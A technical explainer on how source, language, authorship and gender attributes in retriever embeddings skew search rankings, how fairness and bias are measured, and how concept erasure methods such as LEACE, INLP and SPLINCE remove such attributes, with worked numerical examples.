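# Removing source and attribute information from embeddings to reduce bias in search rankings

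## How a document's source can change its place in search results

Dense retrieval is a search method that compares texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, instead of matching keywords. A neural network called the retriever converts the query and every document in the collection into embeddings. The documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's rank first. Web search, company document search and chatbots that look things up before answering all use this method.

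An embedding is meant to capture what a text is about, but it also encodes attributes the searcher may not care about, such as who published the document, what language it is in, whether a person or a language model wrote it, and the gender of the person it describes. Any of these attributes can move a document up or down the results. Concept erasure techniques alter embeddings so that a given kind of predictor can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. The way an attribute enters the calculation of a search score explains why erasing it might improve the ranking.

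### Scores, metrics and probes

A document's score is usually the dot product of its embedding and the query's, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, so many systems instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and depends only on their directions. The two measures are the same for embeddings of length 1.

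Researchers grade the resulting rankings against a list of documents they know to be relevant. Two common metrics are Recall@k and nDCG@k, and neither takes a document's source into account. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If ten documents are relevant and four of them are in the first 20, Recall@20 is 0.4, regardless of their order. nDCG@k does depend on order. In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The score is the total divided by the highest total any ordering could reach, so it falls between 0 and 1.

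Researchers can test whether embeddings contain an attribute at all with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from embeddings alone and tested on held-out documents. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Researchers often report the results as an AUC. For two sources, this is the probability that the probe gives a random document from the first source a higher score than a random document from the second, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation.

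Linear probes can very easily identify a document's source or language from its embedding. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran such probes on six collections, including US Supreme Court case summaries from three publishers and Swiss court summaries in three languages. The AUC was never below 0.986 on unaltered embeddings. These results show that the embeddings contain this information, but not that it affects the order of search results, because a probe can detect a signal too weak to noticeably change a dot product.

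### An embedding as a sum of parts

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give a simple model of the route from attribute to score. They treat an embedding x as a sum:

x = t + a + u + e

Here t is the part due to content, such as topic; a is the part due to attributes for which the researcher has labels, such as source or language; u is the part due to unrecorded attributes; and e is noise. (In the paper's notation, t, a and u are each a matrix times a variable, and for a that variable is the document's source or language label.) The model assumes that all the variables average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The second assumption is strong, since real outlets specialise in topics.

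Now write x₀ for the query's embedding and x₁ for the document's. Multiplying out their dot product gives sixteen smaller products:

x₀·x₁ = t₀·t₁ + a₀·a₁ + t₀·a₁ + a₀·t₁ + (twelve products that involve u or e)

Only t₀·t₁ measures the similarity in content that the searcher wants. The attribute affects the score most directly through a₀·a₁. Suppose a collection has two equally common sources, so that a is some vector b for one and −b for the other. Then a₀·a₁ equals the squared length of b when the query and document share a source, and the negative of that when they don't. This term therefore gives a document from the query's own source an advantage of twice the squared length of b over a document from the other source, regardless of their content.

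The mixed products, t₀·a₁ and a₀·t₁, have less obvious effects. t₀·a₁ is large when the direction that separates the sources overlaps with the direction of the query's topic, so documents in one outlet's house style score as slightly closer to that topic. Through a₀·t₁, the style of the query favours documents on certain topics. Both products can be nonzero even if content and source are uncorrelated, because two variables can be independent across a collection while the directions that encode them overlap. They average out to zero over many random pairs, but they can still affect the ranking a user sees for a single query.

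If every document in the collection has the same source, a₁ is the same for all of them, so t₀·a₁ and a₀·a₁ add the same amount to every score and cannot change the order. The attribute should therefore do most of its harm in collections that mix sources.

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) took 390 laws of the United Arab Emirates, each available in Arabic and English. They kept one language version of each at random and generated questions in a language chosen independently of the document's. One widely used retriever, multilingual-E5-large, put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 88% of questions when the languages matched and for 46% when they differed. When the team restricted each search to documents in the language of the answer, performance became nearly identical for all four combinations of question and document language.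 Some of that recovery may come from having about half as many competing documents, but the pattern fits the model well, because the retriever could match an English question to an Arabic law and failed mainly when English documents were also in the search.

### Two outlets and one query

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two outlets, A and B, each publish half their stories on tax, so topic and source are uncorrelated, as the model requires. Each embedding has only two numbers, (topic, outlet marker). Topic is 1 for tax and 0 otherwise, and the marker is 1 for outlet A and 0 for B. A user searches for stories on tax but phrases the query in A's style, perhaps by pasting in a sentence from one of its articles. The query's embedding is (1, 1.2).

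| Story | Embedding | Dot product with (1, 1.2) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tax | (1, 1) | 2.2 | 1 |
| A, off topic | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 2 |
| B, on tax | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3 |
| B, off topic | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |

An irrelevant story from A ranks above a relevant one from B. With one relevant and one irrelevant story from each outlet, Recall@2 is 0.5, because only one of the two tax stories is in the top two. nDCG@3 is high, at 0.92, but it doesn't measure whether the publisher affected the order. The problem grows with the collection. If each outlet has 100 stories, all 100 of A's come before any of B's, and a reader has to go past 50 irrelevant articles from A to reach B's first tax story.

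Whether this reversal happens depends on the query. For a query (1, m), an off-topic story from A scores m and a tax story from B scores 1. The off-topic story therefore ranks higher exactly when m is greater than 1, meaning the query's embedding puts more weight on the outlet than on the topic. With m = 0.5, every tax story would rank above every other story, though A's tax stories would still rank above B's. With m = 0, the outlet would not affect the ranking, even though a probe could still identify it perfectly from the documents' embeddings.

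The ranking does not depend on the choice of 0 and 1 or on the dot product. Centring both numbers on zero, as Fan and colleagues' model requires, lowers all four scores by 1.1 and does not change the ranking. Cosine similarity also keeps the first three stories in the same order, but it is undefined for the fourth, which is a vector of zeros.

Retrievers in actual use can rank irrelevant passages in the query's language above relevant passages in other languages. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual-E5-large on a pool of passages in which each text appeared in ten languages, so every query had ten relevant passages. For 900 Chinese queries, the first 20 results included an average of 17 irrelevant passages in Chinese and 0.4 in the other nine languages combined. That left fewer than three places for the ten relevant passages. Chinese was among the worst cases,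 and English queries did far better with the same retriever.

The advantage does not always go to documents in the query's language. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, mixed English documents with those of one other language and found that most multilingual retrievers tended to rank unrelated English documents above the relevant document in the query's language. The product a₀·a₁ cannot produce this result, because it favours whichever source matches the query. The more likely cause is that real embeddings have a nonzero average, whereas the model assumes an average of zero. If the average is m, the dot product also contains m·a₁, which gives one language the same bonus for every query.

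### Why training leaves the attribute in place

Developers train retrievers to place related texts close together, but the standard training method gives little reason to expect that this will remove information about source and language from the embeddings.

It is called contrastive training. The developer assembles a batch of pairs, such as a title and the body of the same article, and adjusts the network so that each query scores higher with its own partner than with the other documents in the batch. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, who published the code and data for their retriever, write the loss for one query as

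−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the query's cosine similarity to its partner, the sum runs over all the documents in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. They trained on about 235 million pairs from 29 datasets, in batches of 16,384.

When a batch mixes many datasets, the network can lower this loss by raising the scores of same-source pairs, regardless of their content. This works because a query and its partner nearly always come from the same source, while most of the competitors come from elsewhere. To prevent this, Nussbaum and colleagues filled each batch from a single source. The practice is common. *Ruri* (2024), on a family of Japanese retrievers, adopts it for the same reason and traces it to two earlier models, and *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), on IBM's retrievers, also draws each batch from one dataset.

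Single-source batches remove the reward for encoding the source, but they don't penalize it. Suppose that a shared source adds the same amount k to every score in the batch. Then exp(k/τ) multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels, and the loss is the same whatever the value of k. The network can therefore keep any source information it learned in its earlier training on raw text, where knowing the publication helps to predict a missing word. Fan and colleagues describe the outcome as different sources occupying distinct regions of the embedding space, especially where few training pairs cross sources. Cross-source pairs would discourage this separation, because if a query from A had its partner in B, a bonus for matching sources would raise the loss.

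The same applies to language, since a French title is paired with a French body. Multilingual retrievers also train on some translation pairs, which bring the embeddings of different languages closer together, but according to Fan and colleagues, the large amounts of single-language text tend to push them apart again.

This is an explanation after the fact, since Fan and colleagues studied finished models and did not train any in both ways to compare. Two other findings support it indirectly. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports language bias across many multilingual retrievers and suggests that their training objectives may be responsible. In that study, multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, a keyword method that can match little when the query and document share no words. Hong and colleagues reduced the preference for English by further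 training on only 2,800 examples, each linking an English query and document to a translation of the document. If so few cross-language examples make a clear difference, their scarcity in the original training is a plausible cause of the preference.

### What erasure proposes to do

Concept erasure edits the embeddings after the retriever has produced them and leaves the retriever unchanged. In terms of the model, it tries to delete a from the sum, along with every product that contains a. The most common eraser, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the embeddings that leaves a linear probe no better than a constant guess at predicting the attribute. Making the attribute harder to predict doesn't necessarily make retrieval more accurate or the ranking fairer. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, applied LEACE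 to two systems that match captions to images. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the caption's language fell from over 99% to about chance, but retrieval performance changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, about as much as when they deleted random directions. An overall accuracy score can also hide unfairness. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, searched European Parliament speeches with English queries using multilingual-E5-large. Recall@20 was 0.302 overall but only 0.095 for relevant speeches in other languages. A ranking can also stay unfair after the attribute has been removed from the embeddings. When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) removed gender from the embeddings in *MultiContrievers*, the performance gap between queries about women and queries about men persisted, and they concluded that it probably came from the queries or the documents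 themselves.

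## Deciding which ranking effect is unwanted and measuring it

"Biased ranking" can refer to at least five different effects. A search system can miss relevant documents because they come from a different source than the query. It can rank one of two equivalent documents higher because of who wrote it. It can score two versions of a document differently when only the gendered words have changed. It can give one group most of the readers' attention, and it can answer questions about one group less well than questions about another. Each effect has its own measure, and the same system can do well on one and badly on another, so a team that plans to erase an attribute has to first choose among these effects.

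### Relevant documents from other sources

Recall@k normally counts all the relevant documents, while cross-source Recall@k counts only those whose source differs from the query's. The query must therefore have a source, as when the user searches with an article from a particular outlet or writes in a particular language. In the earlier example of two outlets, A's tax story ranked first and B's ranked third for the query in A's style. Recall@2 was 0.5, the average of 1 for the query's own source and 0 for the other.

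The cross-source value can be low even when every result is relevant. If ten relevant stories from A fill the first ten places, for example, cross-source Recall@10 is 0. It therefore helps to report the same-source value too and to choose a k larger than the usual number of relevant documents.

### Equivalent documents in a different order

Language models can rewrite a passage while keeping its meaning, so researchers can build collections in which each text has a human and a machine version. Early studies of these collections compared nDCG scores computed separately for the two kinds of text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that this comparison can mislead. In their example, people wrote six of the first ten results, including the top two. The top two earn no points because nobody has judged their relevance, while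 the machine-written texts at ranks 3 and 4 do have relevance labels. The machine texts earn 0.93 points and the human texts about 0.7, so the ranking appears to favor machine writing.

Their alternative ignores relevance and looks only at who holds which positions. It gives rank i the same weight as nDCG does, wᵢ = 1/log₂(i + 1), and calculates each source's share of the total weight:

NDSR@k for a source = (sum of wᵢ over the ranks it holds in the first k) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

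ΔNDSR@k = NDSR@k for human text − NDSR@k for machine text

The value ranges from −1, when machines wrote all of the first k results, to +1, when people wrote all of them. In the ten-result example, it is +0.31.

Now take a list of five results with machine-written text at ranks 1 and 3.

| Rank | Writer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | 1.000 |
| 2 | Human | 0.631 |
| 3 | Machine | 0.500 |
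| 4 | Human | 0.431 |
| 5 | Human | 0.387 |

The machine texts have a total weight of 1.500 and the human texts 1.449, out of 2.949. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore (1.449 − 1.500) / 2.949, or about −0.017. This is a slight preference for machine text, although people wrote three of the five results. Swapping the first two results would raise the value to +0.23, so only averages over many queries are worth interpreting.

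A score of zero means "no preference" only if the two kinds of text are equally common. In a collection where people wrote 90% of the documents, a random order would average about +0.8. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using 14 test collections that pair human passages with machine-written counterparts. The wording of the queries also affects the score. The 2025 study found that keyword search favoured human text when people wrote the queries, and that this preference weakened or reversed when a language model rephrased them.

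### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A counterfactual pair is a stricter comparison than a machine paraphrase and its original, which differ in many ways, because only the attribute changes. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) provides such a test for gender. It has 118 gender-neutral queries in seven categories, such as careers, child care and physical capabilities, where skewed results could reinforce a stereotype. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, each in a male, a female and a neutral version, for a total of 708. For "how to become ceo", the title of the relevant document is a question about what enables some men, some women or some people to become CEOs, and the versions differ only in their gendered words. Two reviewers also labelled each query with the gender, if any, that a stereotype would link to it, so researchers can check whether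 a retriever ranks the version matching the stereotype higher.

The measure is the difference between the scores a retriever gives to two versions of a text for the same query. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, compare male with neutral, female with neutral, and male with female versions. They found that in some of the pairs with the largest gaps, the neutral version contained a word from the query, such as "partner" in a query about whether a partner is too tall. Such a gap may come from matching words and have little to do with gender. Comparing the male and female versions mostly avoids this problem, since the queries contain no male or female words.

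A score gap changes the order users see only if a competing document's score falls inside it, and Grep-BiasIR has too few documents per query to tell whether that happens. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, treats gender as binary and reflects Western stereotypes.

### Attention given to each group

Exposure measures quantify how much attention a whole group receives. The best-known test is the Fair Ranking track at TREC, an annual evaluation conference run by the US standards institute NIST. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), the track began in 2019 with searches for academic papers, where the groups were made up of authors, and moved to Wikipedia in 2021. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which volunteers search for articles that need work. Articles near the top are more likely to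 be improved, so a group whose articles rank low stays poorly covered.

The track's measure for a single ranking is attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). It takes three steps:

1. Give each position a weight. The first two places get 1 each, and from there rank i gets 1/log₂(i), so the third gets 0.63 and the fourth 0.5.
2. Add up the weights of each group's documents and divide by the total to get the group's share of attention.
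3. Compare these shares with a target distribution. AWRF is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so 1 is a perfect match.

If a list has two biographies of men followed by two of women, the men receive 2 of the 3.13 points, or 64% of the attention. Whether that is fair depends on the target. Ekstrand and colleagues set the target by averaging the mix of groups among the relevant articles with an outside standard, which is equality for gender and world population for geography. They don't use the mix among relevant articles alone because a system could then score well by reproducing Wikipedia's existing gaps. They don't use equal shares alone because more articles about one group may really be relevant to a topic. If 80% of the relevant biographies are about men, the target for men is 65%, so the list above is within about one percentage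 point of it.

An older measure, from Rekabsaz and Schedl's *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (2020), uses 1,765 queries that don't refer to gender and compares how strongly male and female words, such as "he" and "she", feature in the top results. The score is the male figure minus the female one, which implicitly makes equal presence the target, even if the collection contains far more text about men. Rekabsaz and Schedl note that this does not affect comparisons between retrievers on the same collection, which was their purpose.

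### Queries about different groups

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues object to counting gendered results, because doing so assumes that an unbiased search returns equal numbers of male and female documents. They instead test whether people get equally good answers when searching for women and for men. Their dataset, NQ-gender, comes from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They kept questions that ask for a person and contain a gendered word, then labelled 816 of them by hand, recording the gender and whether it narrows down the answer. It does in "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?", since the film has other characters, but not in a question about the actress who played a particular role, because the role alone identifies her. Gender narrowed down the answer in about half of the 816 questions.

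The bias measure is the difference in retrieval performance, such as nDCG@10, between questions about women and questions about men. Questions about people that don't specify gender act as a control. The difference is easy for users to interpret but hard to trace to a cause, because it can also come from less detailed articles about women or harder questions about them. Erasure can't fix either of these.

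### One system, different results

None of these measures implies another. The cases below are simple, but each describes a ranking that could occur in practice.

| Situation | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant texts are in the first ten, but each of five machine versions is one place above its human original | Recall@10 is 1 for both kinds of text | ΔNDSR@10 is −0.11 |
| Changing a document's gender never changes its score, but 80% of the relevant documents are about men | Counterfactual score gap | Exposure, if the target is equal shares |
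| A quota alternates men and women whatever their scores | Exposure | Counterfactual score gap |
| Results for neutral queries are balanced, but articles about women contain fewer answers | Exposure | Performance gap between queries about women and men |

Results from the TREC track also show that relevance and exposure can vary separately. Of the 27 entries for single rankings in 2022, the one with the highest nDCG (0.724) came eighth on AWRF. It still won because the official score multiplies the two measures, and its lead in relevance outweighed its middling exposure. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) used the same collection to test six models that reorder search results. Across all settings, relevance varied widely, with nDCG@10 ranging from 0.247 to 1.000, but exposure barely changed, with AWRF@10 staying between 0.33 and 0.35.

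### When the attribute should affect the ranking

Sometimes the searcher wants the attribute to affect the ranking, but all five measures treat such an effect as a fault, or at least as something to explain. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of fairness that rules out only unjustified influence of a protected attribute. Its example of justified influence is a ranking of people by height, in which men will tend to come first.

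In legal search, a lawyer with a question about a Texas lease needs Texas decisions. A ruling by the state's highest court binds the lower courts there, whereas one from another state can only persuade them. Jurisdiction and court level should therefore affect the ranking, but the publisher of the case summary should not. If each publisher covers different courts, however, erasing the publisher from the embeddings will also remove some information about the court.

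Whether a gender effect in search rankings is unwanted depends on the query. Chen and colleagues say that documents about women should come first for pregnancy and ovarian cancer, but that gender should make no difference for salary negotiation. Rekabsaz and Schedl had annotators sort their queries by gender, and excluded the 742 that referred to women and the 1,202 that referred to men from their comparison of retrievers. Erasing gender from embeddings does not distinguish between queries in this way, since it changes every embedding in the index. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender, their retrievers got worse at the questions that depended on it.

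News search is harder because the outlet label can carry both unwanted and useful information. A reader may not want an outlet's house style to affect the results but may well want its record of accuracy to. Suppose an organisation gives every outlet a reliability rating. The rating depends only on the outlet, so an eraser that removes all linear information about the outlet also removes all linear information about the rating. A search system that needs the rating should store it in a separate field and add it to the score after erasure.

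In most of these cases, the team can decide whether a ranking effect is unwanted by imagining that only the attribute changes and asking whether a well-informed searcher would want the order to change. If the answer differs between queries, the team should divide the queries into groups before it measures bias.

### Equal treatment and equal exposure

There are two views of what makes a ranking fair when the attribute is irrelevant to the search. One is that documents of equal merit should have equal chances, whatever group they belong to. Under this approach, the searcher loses nothing when one equivalent document replaces another, and no author is penalised for an irrelevant attribute. ΔNDSR on paired texts and the counterfactual score gap both fit this view.

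The other view is that groups should get a fair share of attention, even if individual documents are then treated unequally. A high position in a ranking has consequences, such as helping a job candidate get interviews or a Wikipedia article get edits. Past discrimination may have shaped the collection, or even the scores, so treating documents equally can preserve an old disadvantage.

The two views conflict whenever groups differ in size. Suppose ten documents are equally relevant, eight about group A and two about group B. Equal treatment gives B 20% of the attention on average. Equal exposure gives it 50%, so each document about B gets four times as much attention as one about A. The TREC compromise gives B 35%, so each document about B still gets about twice as much as one about A. With the TREC weights, ranking both documents about B at the top of a list of all ten would give B only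 38% of the attention, so reaching 50% would mean leaving out relevant documents about A or adding irrelevant ones about B.

A single ranking can't fully satisfy either view, since two equivalent documents can't both come first. In another of its tasks, the TREC track dealt with this by asking for 100 rankings per query and averaging the exposure. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues point out that, even with two equally large groups, the top three candidates can easily all come from the same group by chance. With random draws from a big pool, this happens a quarter of the time. They propose calling a ranking unfair only when chance is an unlikely explanation.

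Erasure suits the goal of equal treatment because it can remove a score difference that depends on the attribute. It doesn't add documents about an under-represented group or reserve places for them in the ranking, so a team whose goal is equal exposure will probably need to reorder the results as well.

### Measuring exposure without labels

Exposure measures require a group label for every ranked document. A document's publisher and language are usually recorded, but its author's gender or ethnicity often isn't. Even Wikidata, the source of the TREC labels, lists a country of citizenship for only 74% of the people in it.

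The obvious solution is to train a classifier on some labelled documents and count its predictions in the search results. The count can be badly wrong even if the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose 10% of the results are about women, and the classifier recognises 80% of those but also mislabels 10% of the rest. It will report 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. If both error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

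true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is the correct 10%.

Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* why this correction can fail for search. The error rates come from labelled documents on all subjects, but the results of a search are mostly about one subject, where the classifier's error rates may be different. If it mislabels 20% of the other documents for a particular query, the uncorrected estimate will be 26%, and the correction based on the general rate will only reduce it to 23%. They therefore run the same query on a separate pool of labelled documents and estimate the error rates from the documents it returns. With the right rates, the formula gives 10% again.

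They tested the idea on the 2022 TREC collection, hiding the labels of half the articles and using 10,000 labelled ones as the pool. The fairness score compared the groups' shares in the first 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results with their shares among all the relevant documents. Compared with simple counting, their best method, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions, reduced the average error in this score by 46% for gender, 38% for geography and 25% for the period an article is about. A simpler variant of the correction did worse than counting for the period.

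The method estimates each group's share of a set of results without labelling individual documents, so it can't show where a group's documents rank within the first 50. Its estimates tended to get worse for shorter lists, and the study tested none shorter than 50, although users pay most attention to the first few results. The study also gives no margins of error. People who volunteer their gender or ethnicity may differ from those who don't, in which case the labelled pool would give the wrong error rates. Labelling a sample of documents by hand is probably safer for an audit of the first page of results.

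## Fitting an eraser and applying it to a search index

An eraser takes an embedding and returns an altered one. A team fits it once, on a sample of labelled documents, and then runs the whole index through it. The job has six steps:

1. Choose the attribute and label each sampled document with its class, such as its publisher or language. The collection's metadata usually supplies the labels.
2. Embed the sample with the same retriever and settings that produced the index.
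3. Fit the eraser to the embeddings and labels.
4. Transform every embedding in the index, and rebuild any data structure that speeds up the search, because the vectors have moved.
5. Decide whether to transform queries too.
6. Check that the attribute has gone, using documents outside the sample, and repeat the ranking measurements from before.

The team needs labels to fit and check the eraser, but not to apply it. The eraser applies the same transformation to every embedding, so it also works on new documents with no recorded publisher. The removed information cannot be recovered from the erased embeddings, so the team should keep the originals in case they later want a different eraser.

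The methods below start from labelled embeddings and a trained retriever. Other methods fit an eraser without labels, edit the output of a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits an embedding into many rarely active features), or erase the attribute while the retriever trains.

### Subtracting one direction

For an attribute with two classes, the simplest eraser starts from the difference between the mean embeddings of the classes. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction n. The eraser removes the part of each embedding v that lies along n:

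v′ = v − (v·n)n

If n is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (2, 1), then v·n is 2. Subtracting the component along n gives v′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with n is zero. The two class means differed only along n, so they are now equal.

Huang and colleagues used this method in their 2026 study of the preference for machine-written text. They estimated n by averaging the differences between human passages and machine-written versions of the same passages. Pairs give a cleaner direction than two unrelated sets of text because both versions have the same topic, so topic differences mostly cancel. For each collection they tested, they estimated n from 1,100 pairs in other collections, then transformed the passages but not the queries. Because n comes from other collections, the class means in the tested collection should move closer together but may not coincide.

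### Removing one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds the directions to remove by training classifiers. A linear classifier predicts the attribute from the dot product w·v, where w is its list of weights and v is an embedding. INLP subtracts each embedding's component along w, which moves the embedding into the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. The classifier then predicts the same class for every document. INLP trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

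One round of removal is rarely enough. The original experiments used support vector machines, which set w mainly from the documents nearest the boundary between the classes. Removing w can therefore leave a difference between the class means, which the next classifier uses.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the INLP experiments on gender in word embeddings. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds, whereas subtracting the mean difference took one projection and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on some tests of word similarity and stereotyped associations. But adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements, so those gains probably came from deleting dimensions in general and had little to do with gender.

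### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, turned erasure into an optimisation problem with an exact solution. Let X be the embedding of a random document and Z its class, written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of that class. LEACE finds the matrix P and the constant vector b that

minimise the average of ‖PX + b − X‖², subject to Cov(PX + b, Z) = 0.

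The first part asks for the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. The constraint requires every number in the altered embedding to have zero covariance with every class label. This may look weaker than linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, but the two are equivalent. The link between them is the class means. For class j and the i-th number in the embedding,

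Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = (share of documents in class j) × (mean of Xᵢ in class j − overall mean of Xᵢ).

Every class has some documents, so all the covariances are zero exactly when all the class means are equal. We still need to show that equal class means are equivalent to guardedness.

Suppose every class has the same mean embedding. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so its average output is the same for every class. The losses used to train classifiers are convex, so the average loss over varied outputs is never lower than the loss at their average. A constant guess that gives every document this average output would therefore do at least as well as the predictor.

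If the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. At that guess, all the weights are zero, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is proportional to the gap between a class's mean and the mean of the other documents. At least one gap is nonzero, so a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

For a fixed query, a document's dot-product score is a linear function of its embedding. After LEACE, the average score for any given query is therefore the same for every source, at least over the documents used for fitting.

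The constraint on P is simple. Write Σ_XZ for the table of covariances between embeddings and labels. A linear map multiplies this table by P, so P must satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices do, and the one with the smallest edit is

P = I − W⁺QW, with b = μ − Pμ.

I is the identity matrix and μ is the mean embedding. W whitens the embeddings, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the label after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE centres an embedding, whitens it, isolates the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original embedding.

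The formula is much easier to compare with the simpler method when there are two classes. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, assumed invertible.

Mean difference: v′ = v − δ × (δ·v) / (δ·δ)

LEACE: v′ = v − δ × (δ·Σ⁻¹(v − μ)) / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

The mean-difference method and LEACE both move each embedding along δ, but by different amounts. The mean-difference method removes the embedding's entire component along δ. LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to estimate how much of that component is due to the source, and removes that amount.

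Belrose and colleagues give an example with four documents. The first number in each embedding, 1 or −1, can stand for the topic. The second is the topic plus a source marker, which is also 1 or −1. The embeddings are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). All the information about the source is in the second number, so the mean-difference method sets it to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number, which is what it would have been without the marker. This guards the source just as well, with an average squared change of only 1.

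A larger edit can make a model's predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that deletes the same directions without adjusting for correlations raised it to 3.24.

### The two outlets after erasure

In the earlier example, outlets A and B each published tax stories and other stories in equal numbers, and an embedding consisted of a topic value and an outlet marker. The mean embedding is (0.5, 0.5). The topic has zero covariance with the outlet and the marker has a covariance of 0.25, so Σ_XZ is nonzero only in the marker's coordinate. The topic and the marker are also uncorrelated, so LEACE leaves the topic unchanged and sets every marker to its mean of 0.5.

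The query (1, 1.2) then gives these scores:

| Story | Before erasure | Documents transformed | Documents and query transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tax | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| A, off topic | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| B, on tax | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| B, off topic | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Tax stories score 1.6 and other stories score 0.6, whichever outlet published them. Recall@2 rises from 0.5 to 1. With 100 stories from each outlet, all 100 tax stories would now rank above every other story.

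The result is this clean because the topic was independent of the outlet, which left no topic information in the part that LEACE removed.

### Protecting a chosen target

If the attribute is correlated with something useful, LEACE will remove some of the useful information as well. SPLINCE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second constraint to protect a target for which the team has labels, such as topic:

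PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Y is the target label, so the second equation requires the covariance between the embeddings and the target to stay unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both equations, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. The two equations can't both hold if the attribute and the target lie in the same direction, so the method assumes that they don't after whitening.

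SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions but rearrange the rest differently. Holstege and colleagues proved that this difference doesn't affect a classifier's predictions if someone refits its last layer afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the new weights compensate. Without refitting, the difference generally does matter. Dense retrieval normally involves no refitting, since it computes dot products directly on the vectors.

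The SPLINCE experiments covered classifiers, language models and images, but not search. One experiment aimed to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by a profession's stereotype while keeping factual cues, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. The outcome measure was the factor by which a one-point rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he". For Llama 2 7B, this factor was 15.7 at first, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. For Llama 3 8B, the corresponding factors were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but the models' behaviour still changed even though SPLINCE preserves a covariance.

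Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that prioritizing the target can distort the embeddings more. Choosing a target is difficult for a search index, because users look for thousands of subjects and SPLINCE protects only those with labels.

### Nonlinear erasers

Linear guardedness doesn't prevent a nonlinear probe from recovering the erased information. It also doesn't prevent uneven rankings, because sources with equal average scores can have very different shares of the top results. Suppose source A has documents at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and source B has two at (1, 0). Both means are (1, 0), so a linear eraser leaves the embeddings unchanged. For the query (0, 1), A's documents score 1 and −1 and both of B's score 0, so A's documents rank first and last. To prevent this, an eraser has to match the sources' whole distributions, not just their means.

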